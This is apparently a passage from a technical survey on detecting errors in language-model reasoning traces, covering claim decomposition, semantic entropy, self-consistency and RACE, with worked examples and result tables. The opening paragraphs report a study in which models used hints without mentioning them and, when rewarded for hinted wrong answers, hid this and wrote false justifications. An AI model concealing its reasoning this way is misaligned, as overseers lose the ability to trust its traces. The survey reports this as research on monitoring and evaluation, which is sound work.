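Even a perfectly labelled trace may not show how the model arrived at its answer. In 2025 Anthropic tested this by adding hints, some correct and some incorrect, to multiple-choice questions. Some hints were stated openly, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, while others were hidden in what looked like metadata. The researchers checked that the models used the hints, then looked for mentions of them in the traces.

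Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For one group of prompts, which included a claim that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer, the figures were 41% and 19%, respectively. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained models with rewards for choosing the wrong answers that the hints suggested. The models learned to choose those answers more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings they disclosed this in under 2% of traces. They often wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead.

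Anthropic points out that the questions were easy enough to answer without a trace, and that a model might be unable to hide its reasoning on harder questions. Both models are also well behind current ones. The experiment shows that a trace can omit a cause of the answer, but its percentages don't apply to long mathematical traces.

Other results suggest that trace and answer are loosely connected even without hints. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 434 of 697 incorrect traces (62%) didn't contain enough reasoning to derive the number the model gave. Some stopped early, some contradicted the answer, and others just confirmed a number that appeared before any counting. Some providers show only a summary of the trace, which may explain part of the gap between trace and answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that models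 often answer correctly even when an inserted error has corrupted the written reasoning.

A detector that predicts wrong answers from trace errors can therefore miss a wrong answer whose cause never appears in the trace, and raise a false alarm when the answer doesn't depend on the error it found. It may still catch the wrong answer if the trace gives a false justification for it, since an argument for a wrong answer usually needs a false claim somewhere. How well trace errors predict wrong answers has to be measured for each model and task, by comparing how often answers are wrong when the trace contains a labelled error and when it doesn't. In the physics solutions, 78% of answers were wrong when the solution contained an error and none were wrong when it didn't. That link is unusually strong, and it comes from tidy numbered solutions in which a misreading could count as an error.

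### Which target suits which use

The right target depends on what someone will do when the detector raises an alarm.

| Use | Target | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to show an answer, add a warning or look the matter up | Wrong final answer | An error that the model has repaired does no harm to someone who reads only the answer. |
| Stopping a model while it is still reasoning | Trace gone wrong as a whole | The model may correct a single wrong step in the next sentence. |
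| Showing a person where to start checking | First wrong step | The reviewer can take the earlier steps as sound. |
| Finding the cause of a wrong answer, or the place to restart from | Wrong step that later steps rely on | Correcting a step that the answer doesn't use leaves the answer as it was. |
| Publishing the reasoning itself, for example as a worked solution for students | Any wrong step | Readers may learn a false claim even if the answer is right. |

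## Splitting a trace into claims that can be checked

To show where a trace goes wrong, a detector has to score its parts separately, which means the trace must first be divided. Researchers faced this problem earlier with long factual texts such as biographies. They usually solve it with claim decomposition, in which a language model breaks a text into claims and a detector checks each claim alone. This works better for lists of facts than for arguments, because an argument depends on how its claims connect.

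### How decomposition works on factual texts

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three chatbots for biographies of 183 people and divided each biography into atomic facts, short sentences that each convey one piece of information. ChatGPT's sentences averaged 4.4 facts each, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so one label per sentence would have been too coarse.

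Min and colleagues used a language model to split each biography into atomic facts, which annotators corrected. Other annotators then compared each fact with English Wikipedia. A biography's FActScore is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports, and ChatGPT's biographies averaged 58%. They also built an automatic version, in which a language model splits the text and checks each fact against Wikipedia passages.

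SAFE, a 2024 system by Wei and colleagues, follows the same pattern but checks claims with Google Search. The choice of source may matter little. The evaluator in *FactAlign* (2024) searches Wikipedia instead, and its counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated with SAFE's at 0.93 and 0.82, respectively.

Each claim also has to make sense on its own. Nobody can look up "He won it in 1998" without knowing who he is and what he won, so the splitting model has to replace pronouns and vague references with names.

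The FActScore formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact counts equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Biographies roughly meet these conditions. Reasoning traces don't meet the condition that every fact counts equally, because one wrong step can make the answer wrong while another is an aside that doesn't affect it.

### Turning claims into questions

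FActScore and SAFE need an outside source. Semantic entropy needs only the model, but it compares several answers to one question, and a claim from the middle of a biography has no question. Simply sampling each sentence again doesn't help, as Farquhar and colleagues explain, because the new sentence may describe the person's family instead of their profession. The samples then differ even when the model knows the facts. Their solution is to reconstruct the missing questions:

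1. GPT-4 writes a biography, and a language model extracts its claims. One might be "Ada Holt joined the observatory in 1961."
2. For each claim, a language model writes questions that the claim could answer, such as "When did Ada Holt join the observatory?" and "What did Ada Holt do in 1961?"
3. GPT-4 answers each question three times.
4. A program groups the three answers and the original claim by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, counting each of the four as a quarter.
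5. The claim's score is its average entropy over all of its questions.

If all four statements agree, the entropy is 0. If one differs from the other three, it is 0.56, and if all four differ, it is 1.39. Suppose GPT-4 answers 1961 every time for the first question but names three other events for the second. The average is then 0.69, even though the date never varied. A vague question can therefore make a well-known fact look doubtful, and averaging reduces this effect but doesn't remove it.

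Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 150 hand-labelled claims about 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. It had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The test was small, but *SeSE* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) later applied semantic entropy to 7,407 claims from DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, about a quarter of which were false. The AUROC ranged from 78% to 85%. The paper's own method, which scores a claim by its links to several sampled texts, reached 81% to 86%. Claim-level detection therefore still works on factual text from fairly recent models.

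### Adapting other short-answer detectors

Bakman and colleagues tried three approaches to applying their 19 methods to single claims. Each method takes a question and an answer as input, and the approaches differ in what they provide for these inputs.

| Strategy | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | The original prompt | The claim |
| Question generation | A new question that the claim answers | The claim |
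| Question and answer generation | A new question that the claim answers | The model's fresh answer |

In the third strategy, a claim gets the highest possible uncertainty if the fresh answer doesn't match it.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, with 50 prompts from a set of biographies and 50 from LongFact-Objects, which covers 38 topics. The labels came from SAFE's procedure. The third strategy generally worked best and the naive one worst. Asking five questions per claim and averaging the scores almost always worked better than asking one.

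Even so, the methods ranked claims noticeably less well than they ranked TriviaQA answers. On TriviaQA, the best method had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.78 with Llama and 0.77 with GPT-4o-mini. The methods also did worse on LongFact-Objects than on the biographies. Some of the loss may come from the splitting. The first pass often left several claims in one sentence, so Bakman and colleagues had to run the splitter twice.

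*IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) addresses errors that checking for agreement between samples misses. A model that gets a person's profession wrong tends to invent a career to match, and if it makes the same first mistake in every sample, the samples agree. In one example, the model's answers became inconsistent only when the researchers asked about the profession in a separate session.

IUQ combines two measurements for each claim. The first is the share of five sampled texts that support the claim. For the second, the model answers questions about the claim without seeing the text, then estimates how much these answers contradict the claim and earlier claims. Uncertainty about one claim also adds to the uncertainty of later claims, with a weight that shrinks with distance.

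Averaged over six models, IUQ's AUROC was 86% on biographies and 74% on LongFact, compared with 83% and 72% for the share of supporting texts alone. With GPT-4o on biographies, IUQ only matched the best existing method, at 75%. When Fan and colleagues switched off the carrying-over for four of the models, about three quarters of the improvement remained, so most of it came from the separate questions.

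That is discouraging for traces, where inherited errors matter most. Weighting claims by distance works only if a claim depends mainly on its neighbours, but the last step of a trace may depend on the second. The method also requires many generated answers. GPT-4o had to write 61,161 of them for 485 texts, or about 126 per text. Anyone who reimplements IUQ should check the released code, because the printed formula multiplies support by doubt and would assign zero uncertainty to a claim that no sample supports.

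### Where the recipe fails on a trace

A claim such as "so x = 12" has no meaning without knowing what x is and where the equation came from. The hay trace from the previous section contains "c = 8", which a splitter could rewrite as "The farm has 8 cows." The matching question is how many cows a farm has if its 20 hens and cows have 56 legs in total. To answer it, the model must solve the first half of the problem again.

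The fresh answers are then new solutions instead of recalled facts. Comparing them amounts to running self-consistency on part of the problem, so it misses any mistake the model makes every time.

The recipe works for self-contained calculations. Step 6 gives 514 kg as a week's hay for the 8 cows. A model that answers the same question from scratch will probably get 504 kg, and the contradiction reveals the error.

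Suppositions cause false alarms. If the splitter turns "Suppose half of the animals are cows" into the claim "Half of the animals are cows", fresh answers to "What share of the animals are cows?" will contradict it. Keeping the word "Suppose" leaves no fact to ask about.

Inherited errors make the label depend on the rewriting. Step 7 concludes that 34 bales of 15 kg are not enough. Two reasonable rewrites get opposite labels:

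- "34 bales are not enough to feed the cows for a week" is false, because the cows eat 504 kg and 34 bales hold 510 kg.
- "34 bales are not enough for 514 kg of hay" is true.

The first includes the inherited error and the second doesn't, so the splitter determines what counts as an error without anyone having decided on that definition.

Biographies have a milder version of this problem. Min and colleagues' annotators marked about 10% of ChatGPT's facts as irrelevant, mostly because they depended on unsupported earlier facts. Accuracy also fell towards the end of the biographies. Min and colleagues suggest that early errors lead to later ones, and that facts that appear late are often rarer in the model's training text.

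### An argument in which every claim passes

The hardest case is an invalid inference between true statements. Suppose a model has to decide whether 97 is prime and writes this trace:

| Step | Claim after splitting | True? |
|---|---|---|
| 97 is odd, so 2 does not divide it. | 2 does not divide 97. | Yes |
| 9 + 7 = 16, which is not a multiple of 3, so 3 does not divide it. | 3 does not divide 97. | Yes |
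| It does not end in 0 or 5, so 5 does not divide it. | 5 does not divide 97. | Yes |
| So it is prime. | 97 is prime. | Yes |

Every claim is true, and a model would probably confirm each one no matter how many times it was asked. But the argument is wrong because it omits the check for divisibility by 7. The same four steps would "prove" that 91 is prime, although 91 = 7 × 13.

The error was in the inference marked by "so", which the splitter removed. Restoring it as a fifth claim, "If 2, 3 and 5 do not divide 97, then 97 is prime", doesn't solve the problem, because a model may accept that claim only because it was trained on the fact that 97 is prime. The checker has to test whether the conclusion follows from the premises alone. It doesn't, since 91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 either, yet it equals 7 × 13.

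### Errors that splitting introduces

Splitting can also damage ordinary factual text. Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, examined texts that a fact-checking system judged correctly when they were whole and wrongly after splitting. They found four kinds of error, all of which could occur in the traces above:

- Omission: the splitter leaves out a detail or a logical relation, such as the "so" before "it is prime".
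- Ambiguity: a claim keeps a vague reference, such as "they eat 514 kg".
- Over-decomposition: the splitter produces repeated or trivial claims.
- Altered meaning: the claim no longer matches the text, as when "suppose" disappears.

They then measured the effect on accuracy using two splitting methods. FActScore's method is designed to produce the smallest possible claims, while VeriScore's extracts only claims that a source could verify, so it produces fewer. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts. Guessing would score 50%.

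| Texts | Checker | Whole text (%) | VeriScore split (%) | FActScore split (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| Single claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT responses | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT responses | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. The table supports this only loosely, since GPT-4o-mini gained from the coarser split. Splitting too finely seems to be the more consistent problem for the stronger checkers. The rule for combining claim scores may also have contributed, because one low score can pull down the verdict on a long list of claims.

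They explain this as a trade-off between checking simpler claims and introducing more errors. A checker's accuracy on a whole text is A(k₀)(1 − e), where A(k₀) is its accuracy before accounting for search errors and e is the chance that the search returns misleading evidence. After splitting, its accuracy is A(k₁)(1 − E), where A(k₁) is the accuracy on the simpler claims and E combines the errors from splitting with those from several searches.

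For example, suppose e is 5% and E is 20%. A strong checker that scores 80% on whole texts and 90% on simple claims falls from 76% to 72% after splitting, once e and E are included. A weak checker that scores 55% on whole texts and 75% on simple claims rises from 52% to 60%.

Hu and colleagues tested the effect of splitting on 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences by telling GPT-4o exactly how many claims to produce. For single sentences, the F1 score fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 without splitting to 0.73 with six claims, then fell back to 0.62 with nine. The best number of claims never exceeded the number of sentences.

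Better splitting recovers much of the loss. With FActScore's method, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the ChatGPT responses rose from 57.9% to 67.0% when a model checked its own split for the four kinds of error and revised it. This was slightly above the result for whole texts.

Other studies disagree about whether splitting helps. *CREDENCE* (2026) warns that when a checker is given a whole text and the evidence strongly supports two of its three assertions, the checker may overlook that the evidence contradicts the third. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same failure where its splitter left a compound claim intact. In *MiniCheck* (2024), however, splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4 and multiplied the cost by two to four. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), splitting claims about numbers into yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy, mainly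 because some questions led the checker to side issues.

*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) partly explains why splitting a claim into smaller ones doesn't always help verification. On one dataset, splitting raised the F1 score by 6 points when each small claim came with its own evidence, but barely changed it when every small claim came with the evidence for the whole. On another dataset, splitting without matched evidence lowered the score by nearly 7 points. Each claim in a reasoning trace also has its own evidence, the earlier steps it relies on, but ordinary decomposition discards those steps.

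### Sentences, paragraphs or subtasks

A tester who keeps the trace's own text still has to choose a unit to split it into. FActScore divides a text into sentences before extracting claims, while SAFE starts with paragraphs. A trace can also be split into subtasks, each a run of steps that produces one intermediate result. The hay trace has three subtasks: find the number of cows, find the weekly hay, and find the number of bales.

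The table treats each numbered step of that trace as a paragraph and counts only parts that introduce an error themselves. Whether a subtask is counted depends on its result.

| Unit | Parts | Parts with an error | What the unit hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 10 | 2 | Which part of the sentence is wrong, and what "That is too many" refers to |
| Paragraph | 8 | 2 | A mistake and its correction, if both are in the same paragraph |
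| Subtask | 3 | 1 | Any mistake that the model repairs before the subtask ends |

Step 3 shows the first problem. It sets up the right equation, mistakenly derives 2c = 36 from it, and then correctly solves 2c = 36 to get c = 18. A single label for the sentence can't show which part is wrong. A label for the whole subtask would miss the error, because the model corrects it in step 4 and ends with the right number of cows.

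Errors therefore make up 20%, 25% or 33% of the same trace, depending on the unit. Flagging the slip in step 3 is correct if the units are sentences but a false alarm if they are subtasks. Results from studies with different units aren't directly comparable, even if the studies all call them "steps".

Checking a trace by subtask suits someone who cares only about the answer, because repaired mistakes don't count, while checking by sentence suits someone who wants to find the exact error. No fixed size works for a whole trace, because a sentence may contain three equations or none. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) reports a similar problem with fixed splitting rules in factual texts that vary in density.

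### Checking each step against its premises

Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs*, keep the steps as they are but link each one to its premises. They define these as the smallest set of earlier steps that lets a reader verify the step. Leaving out any of them would make the step impossible to verify. Their method has four stages:

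1. A language model reads the solution up to a given step and lists that step's premises.
2. The model checks the step alone for mathematical errors.
3. The model checks whether the step is logically consistent with its premises, without seeing the other steps.
4. A program follows the links and marks every sound step that rests on a faulty one. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error; it is the same as an inherited error.

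They tested it on solutions by Llama-3.1-8B to problems from four mathematics datasets. These are the shares of steps that two checkers labelled correctly in solutions with wrong answers to GSM8K problems:

| Checker | What it sees | Correct steps (%) | Steps with their own error (%) | Steps with an inherited error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | All earlier steps | 97 | 61 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Premises it identified | 89 | 75 | 58 |
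| GPT-4o | All earlier steps | 96 | 48 | 13 |
| GPT-4o | Premises it identified | 94 | 55 | 45 |

Detection of inherited errors improved most, probably because the program now finds them by following links, so the checker no longer has to recognize them. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels. Mukherjee and colleagues inspected 71 samples by hand and found problems with the error labels in 5.

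Supplying premises helped the checkers find more errors, but it also increased false alarms. With premises, Llama-3.1-70B wrongly flagged 11% of correct steps instead of 3%, which matters because most steps in a trace are correct. Lu and colleagues found that 14% of the steps in the distilled DeepSeek model's traces introduced an error. At that share, using premises would mean about two more errors found and seven more false alarms per 100 steps. False alarms increased much less for GPT-4o. They increased far more for the smallest checker, Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy on GSM8K solutions with right answers fell from 92% to 65%.

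Premise links solve some of the problems that make ordinary decomposition fail. The checker can accept step 2 of the hay trace as a valid consequence of the supposition in step 1, without checking whether half of the animals really are cows. The premises also show what "they" and "c" refer to, if the list is complete. The larger checkers usually found at least 90% of the premises, and giving them the reference premises instead changed their accuracy only slightly.

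The argument about 97 could still pass. A checker should reject it under Mukherjee and colleagues' definition, because the three divisibility tests don't verify the conclusion. But their third stage checks for logical consistency, and "97 is prime" is consistent with the three tests. It is safer to ask the checker whether the step must be true if its premises are true.

The program may also mark a correction as an error. Step 4 of the hay trace begins "That is too many", which refers to the wrong result in step 3, so a model may list step 3 as a premise. The program would then mark step 4 as an inherited error, along with the correct step 5 that builds on it. To avoid this, the links would have to record whether a step uses an earlier one or rejects it. How often this happens in long traces is unknown, because Llama-3.1-8B is not a reasoning model.

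## Detectors that compare several samples: semantic entropy and self-consistency

A detector can avoid dividing the trace by running the model several times on the same question and measuring how much the outputs disagree, as semantic entropy and self-consistency do. With a reasoning model, such a detector can compare whole traces or only final answers, but both choices cause problems.

### The semantic entropy algorithm

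Kuhn and colleagues compute semantic entropy in three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that a reader could infer either one from the other.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster and take the entropy of the totals.

The clustering uses DeBERTa, a small language model trained to judge whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. DeBERTa receives each answer with the question in front of it, because "Paris" alone isn't a claim. The program compares each new answer with only one member of each existing cluster, which takes fewer comparisons than checking every pair (45 for ten answers).

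The entropy is −Σ p ln p, where p is a cluster's share of the total. Suppose a model solves the hay problem ten times, and seven runs end in 34 bales, two in 35 and one in 36.

| Answer | Samples | Share p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 bales | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 35 bales | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 36 bales | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.80 |

The score is 0 if all ten answers agree and 2.30, the natural logarithm of 10, if all ten differ.

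This example uses the discrete version, which counts samples, so it works even when a provider hides token probabilities. The original version uses those probabilities. In Kuhn and colleagues' example, "Paris" has a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 if all three count as different answers and 0.33 if the first two are grouped in one cluster.

Implementations also differ in the last step. Kuhn and colleagues' published estimator averages −ln p over the clusters with equal weight, while later papers weight each cluster by its share. For the shares in the table, equal weighting gives 1.42 and weighting by share gives 0.80, so a threshold from one implementation may not suit another.

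### Majority agreement and SelfCheckGPT

Self-consistency was first used to improve answers. The model writes several traces, and the program returns the most common final answer. The share of samples that give that answer also serves as a confidence score, which is 0.7 in the hay example. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) describes the premise that a complex problem has several routes to one correct answer, while errors lead to different answers.

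The majority share does not depend on how the remaining runs split. If the other three runs had given three different answers, the share would still be 0.7, but the semantic entropy would rise from 0.80 to 0.94.

*SelfCheckGPT* (2023) works on longer text. It samples extra outputs and checks each sentence of the original against them, giving a high score to any sentence they contradict. One version checks with an entailment model, and another prompts a language model. In tests on 238 GPT-3 texts, mostly about people, the prompted version was clearly the best but needed a lot of computation.

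Unlike semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT scores a particular answer. If the model's main answer to the hay problem is 34 bales, three of the ten samples contradict it, whereas nine contradict a main answer of 36. Semantic entropy is 0.80 in both cases because it depends only on how the samples are distributed among the different answers.

### Why whole traces rarely match

Two correct traces can take different routes. One solution to the hay problem solves 4c + 2(20 − c) = 56 for c. Another starts from the assumption that all 20 animals are hens, which gives 40 legs, and attributes the 16 missing legs to 8 cows with two extra legs each. Both lead to 34 bales, but neither text entails the other, because each contains statements that the other lacks.

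The mutual entailment test therefore puts the two traces in separate clusters. Ten correct traces that take ten different routes have a semantic entropy of 2.30, the same as ten traces with ten different mistakes.

This problem already appears in outputs much shorter than a trace. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*, studied Llama-3.1-8B, whose answers averaged 4.1 words over five question sets. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the number of clusters rose with average answer length (correlation 0.83). As the number of clusters approaches the number of samples, discrete semantic entropy approaches a constant and no longer separates right answers from wrong ones.

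Different reasons are also weak evidence that an answer is wrong. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) compared six models on clinical questions. Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers, but the clinical concepts they cited overlapped by only 9%. Samples from a single model probably overlap more, but a detector that treated different reasons as a warning would still flag many answers on which the models agree.

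Checking for contradictions is a looser test than requiring mutual entailment, since two routes to the same result need not contradict each other. Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) tried this on raw traces in *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection*. They cut the main trace into paragraphs and used an entailment model to estimate how strongly five other traces contradicted each one. On TriviaQA, the AUROC ranged from 52% to 70% across six reasoning models. Suppositions may partly explain this weak result, since they can cause false alarms here as they do when a detector checks single claims.

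### Similarity instead of entailment

Several newer measures replace mutual entailment with a degree of similarity. *SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) converts each question and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then groups answers into clusters if their embeddings have an average cosine similarity of at least 0.95, and computes an entropy from the clusters.

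They illustrate the difference with six answers to a question about the third planet from the sun:

- "It is Earth"
- "The answer is Earth"
- "I think it could be Earth"
- "The answer is Saturn"
- "It is not Earth, it's Saturn"
- "Mars"

Embeddings gave the three clusters a person would expect, while mutual entailment gave five. For example, "It is not Earth, it's Saturn" entails "The answer is Saturn", but not the reverse, because the shorter answer doesn't mention Earth. The entropy is 1.01 with three clusters and 1.56 with five, so the same answers look much less certain under mutual entailment.

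SINdex also multiplies each cluster's share by the average similarity inside the cluster. This affects the score much less than the clustering does. With a threshold of 0.95, the average similarity is at least 0.95, so no share changes by more than 5%. In the hay example, similarities of 0.97 and 0.96 in the two larger clusters would raise the score from 0.80 to 0.81.

The printed formula doesn't define the average similarity for a cluster of one answer, which has no pairs to compare, so anyone who reimplements it must choose a value. Choosing 1 leaves the share unchanged, while choosing 0 would give ten completely different answers a score of 0, the same as perfect agreement.

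Abdaljalil and colleagues report AUROC gains of up to 9.3% over semantic entropy, but their labels may favour their method. They counted an answer as correct if the similarity between its embedding and the reference answer's was above 0.95, so an embedding error could affect both the label and the detector. The models they tested, including Llama 2 and Falcon, are also out of date.

Nguyen and colleagues drop clusters altogether. Their measure, SNNE, compares every answer with every answer in the sample:

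SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ)/τ)

Here n is the number of answers, f is the similarity of two answers, and τ controls how strongly the closest answers dominate. Suppose three answers each form their own cluster, with τ = 1 and a similarity of 1 between an answer and itself. The score is −2.03 if each pair has a similarity of 0.9, and −1.60 if each pair has a similarity of 0.1. A higher score means more uncertainty. Discrete semantic entropy is 1.10 in both cases.

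SNNE outperformed semantic entropy on question answering, summarization and translation. Nguyen and colleagues did not test it on outputs of several sentences, and they note that mathematical expressions and code may need a different similarity function. This matters for traces because "504 kg" and "514 kg" look alike but only one is correct.

SeSE, the graph-based method of Zhao and colleagues, also records partial relationships between answers. It weights the link between two answers by the probability that one entails the other plus half the probability that they are neutral, so two derivations that neither imply nor contradict each other would count as partly related. That might suit reasoning traces, but the published tests cover short answers and factual claims.

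### Errors that every sample repeats

A detector that compares only final answers avoids most of these problems, since two numbers or option letters are easy to match. But it doesn't check the trace, and it can't detect a mistake that the model makes in every sample.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much these repeated errors matter. They took the model's most probable answer to each question and sampled 15 more. If all 16 answers were wrong and meant the same thing, they called the answer a self-consistent error. They then built two test sets for each model, with the same number of errors and the same number of correct answers in both. The errors in one set were all self-consistent, while the errors in the other came from questions where the model's answers varied across samples.

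Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy's AUROC was 82% to 92% on errors that varied between samples and 36% to 54% on errors that repeated. Asking the model whether its own answer was true worked better on repeated errors, with an AUROC of 53% to 75%.

An AUROC near or below 50% follows almost directly from the definition. If every sample agrees, the discrete entropy is 0, the lowest possible score. A repeated error can therefore tie with a unanimous correct answer, but it can never score higher than a correct answer. If a share u of the correct answers is unanimous, the AUROC is u/2, or 40% when u is 80%. The measured AUROC can be slightly higher because the detector used ten samples, which may have varied even where the 15 did not.

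Tan and colleagues counted repeated errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many repeated errors as smaller models, or slightly more. Repeated errors therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors. These models came out in 2024 and answered short questions without long traces, so the trend may not hold for current reasoning models.

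Althoubi found that reasoning makes wrong answers match more often, and also counted the different final answers Qwen3-8B gave to the 500 MATH-500 problems. With eight samples per problem, the model gave 522 different answers with reasoning off and 339 with reasoning on. Part of the drop comes from higher accuracy, since all correct answers to a problem are the same.

Other studies show how misleading agreement can be:

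- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond. When more than 80% of samples agreed, the model was still wrong 48% of the time, according to Althoubi, who warns that the study did not log the exact model versions. Some of the agreement came from the position of the options. Shuffling them cut the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%.
- *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which a model gave a probability of at least 95%. On these, self-consistency had an AUROC of 54% for Mistral-7B and 52% for Qwen-8B. The selection makes the task harder, because it removes most answers on which a model visibly hesitates.
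- *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports that agreement on wrong answers was "essentially mechanical" in open-weight models. One answer usually comes out ahead even when the samples are scattered, so a small lead is weak evidence that the answer is right.

Giving more weight to confident samples does little to improve the accuracy of a majority vote. Althoubi compared seven ways of doing this with a plain majority vote, using eight models and five question sets. None of the 280 combinations significantly improved accuracy. Weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56% of the time. No weighting can correct an error when every sample gives the same wrong answer.

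A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's repeated errors were also repeated errors for Llama-3.1-70B. They therefore gave each answer to another model and combined probes on the activations of both models. On SciQ, a set of science questions, this raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's repeated errors from 79% to 87%.

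Different models share some errors. On 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude models often chose the same wrong option, with high agreement among each model's own samples. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* treats this analysis as exploratory and notes that some of the reference answers may be wrong. So although agreement between two models is better evidence that an answer is correct than agreement among one model's samples, it doesn't prove that the answer is correct.

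### RACE compares summaries of the traces

In principle, a detector could catch some repeated errors when the traces disagree even though the answers match. Wang, Su and colleagues give an example from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining two facts. A distilled DeepSeek model answered "New York City" in three of four outputs, but the traces for those three gave different and often false reasons.

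RACE (Reasoning and Answer Consistency Evaluation), published at AAAI in March 2026, is designed for such cases. The model first produces a main output by always choosing the most probable next token, then samples five more outputs at temperature 1. A summariser reduces each trace to the steps that lead to its answer, and RACE computes four signals.

| Signal | What RACE measures |
|---|---|
| Reasoning consistency | How strongly the five other summaries contradict each step of the main summary |
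| Answer uncertainty | The SINdex score of the sampled answers |
| Reasoning-answer alignment | How hard it is to predict the sampled answers from the main summary |
| Internal coherence | The share of names and other entities in the main trace that its summary leaves out |

The reasoning consistency signal gives more weight to steps that receive more attention from the answer's tokens inside the summariser. The alignment signal is the summariser's average uncertainty per token when it has to reproduce each sampled answer. The coherence signal rests on the assumption that a trace with many abandoned ideas is more likely to lead to a bad answer. It is the share of the trace's entities that the summary drops, so if a trace mentions 20 entities and the summary keeps 8, the signal is 0.6.

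RACE adds the four signals with equal weights, but their ranges differ, so some can affect the total more than others. For example, the coherence signal can't exceed 1, while the entropy of five different answers is 1.6.

#### Training the summariser

The summariser is a version of Llama-3.1-8B that Wang, Su and colleagues trained in four stages:

1. A distilled DeepSeek model answered 12,576 questions that require several facts.
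2. Qwen2.5-32B wrote six summaries of each trace.
3. A program kept summaries from which Qwen2.5-32B could reach the same answer, then selected a short one with few steps. It discarded this summary if an entailment model found that the trace did not support every step.
4. The summariser learned from 2,000 of the remaining examples.

The training mainly made the summaries shorter. On NQ-Open, a set of questions from Google searches, the trained summariser wrote about 85 to 100 tokens per trace, compared with 330 to 420 for the same Llama model before training. Training raised RACE's AUROC by one point or less for four of the five reasoning models, and from 71% to 76% for QwQ-32B.

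#### What each signal adds

Wang, Su and colleagues tested six reasoning models on four question sets. RACE beat SINdex in 23 of the 24 combinations, and its average score across all 24 was 3.7 points higher. The exception was QwQ-32B on SQuAD, where RACE scored 77%, SINdex 79% and ordinary semantic entropy 80%.

Much of RACE's advantage over comparing raw traces comes from summarising them first. On HotpotQA, agreement between raw traces had an AUROC of 58% to 66% across five reasoning models. Agreement between summaries reached 75% to 80%, about as good as comparing the answers with SINdex. Removing agreement between summaries from RACE lowered its AUROC by 2 to 3 points, while removing internal coherence lowered it by less than half a point.

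The improvement doesn't prove that RACE detects faulty reasoning. The summariser receives the final answer and is instructed to extract the steps that lead to it. The example summary in its prompt even ends with the answer. Two summaries may therefore contradict each other only because their answers differ. Zollicoffer and colleagues likewise warn that such methods may succeed by using the answer instead of assessing the reasoning.

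The test labels mark only whether the main answer is right, so they can't resolve this question. A more direct test would apply RACE to Tan and colleagues' repeated errors, where the answers all agree and any useful signal must come from something other than their agreement. Wang, Su and colleagues report no such result.

Their traces were also fairly short. They limited outputs to 2,048 tokens and excluded any trace a reasoning model had not finished by then, which probably removed many of the harder questions. None of the four sets tests mathematics, where traces are often much longer.

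### The same answers, scored by different methods

In the RACE experiments, Wang, Su and colleagues also tested older detectors on reasoning models, applying the detectors only to the final answers. These are the AUROCs on TriviaQA, in percent. The Qwen model is Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which isn't a reasoning model.

| Model | Semantic entropy | SelfCheckGPT (entailment) | SINdex | Raw-trace agreement | RACE |
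|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, direct answer | 80.8 | 67.9 | 84.3 | 73.5 | 87.0 |
| Qwen, step by step | 83.6 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 69.7 | 89.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.3 | 75.4 | 77.2 | 60.4 | 80.6 |
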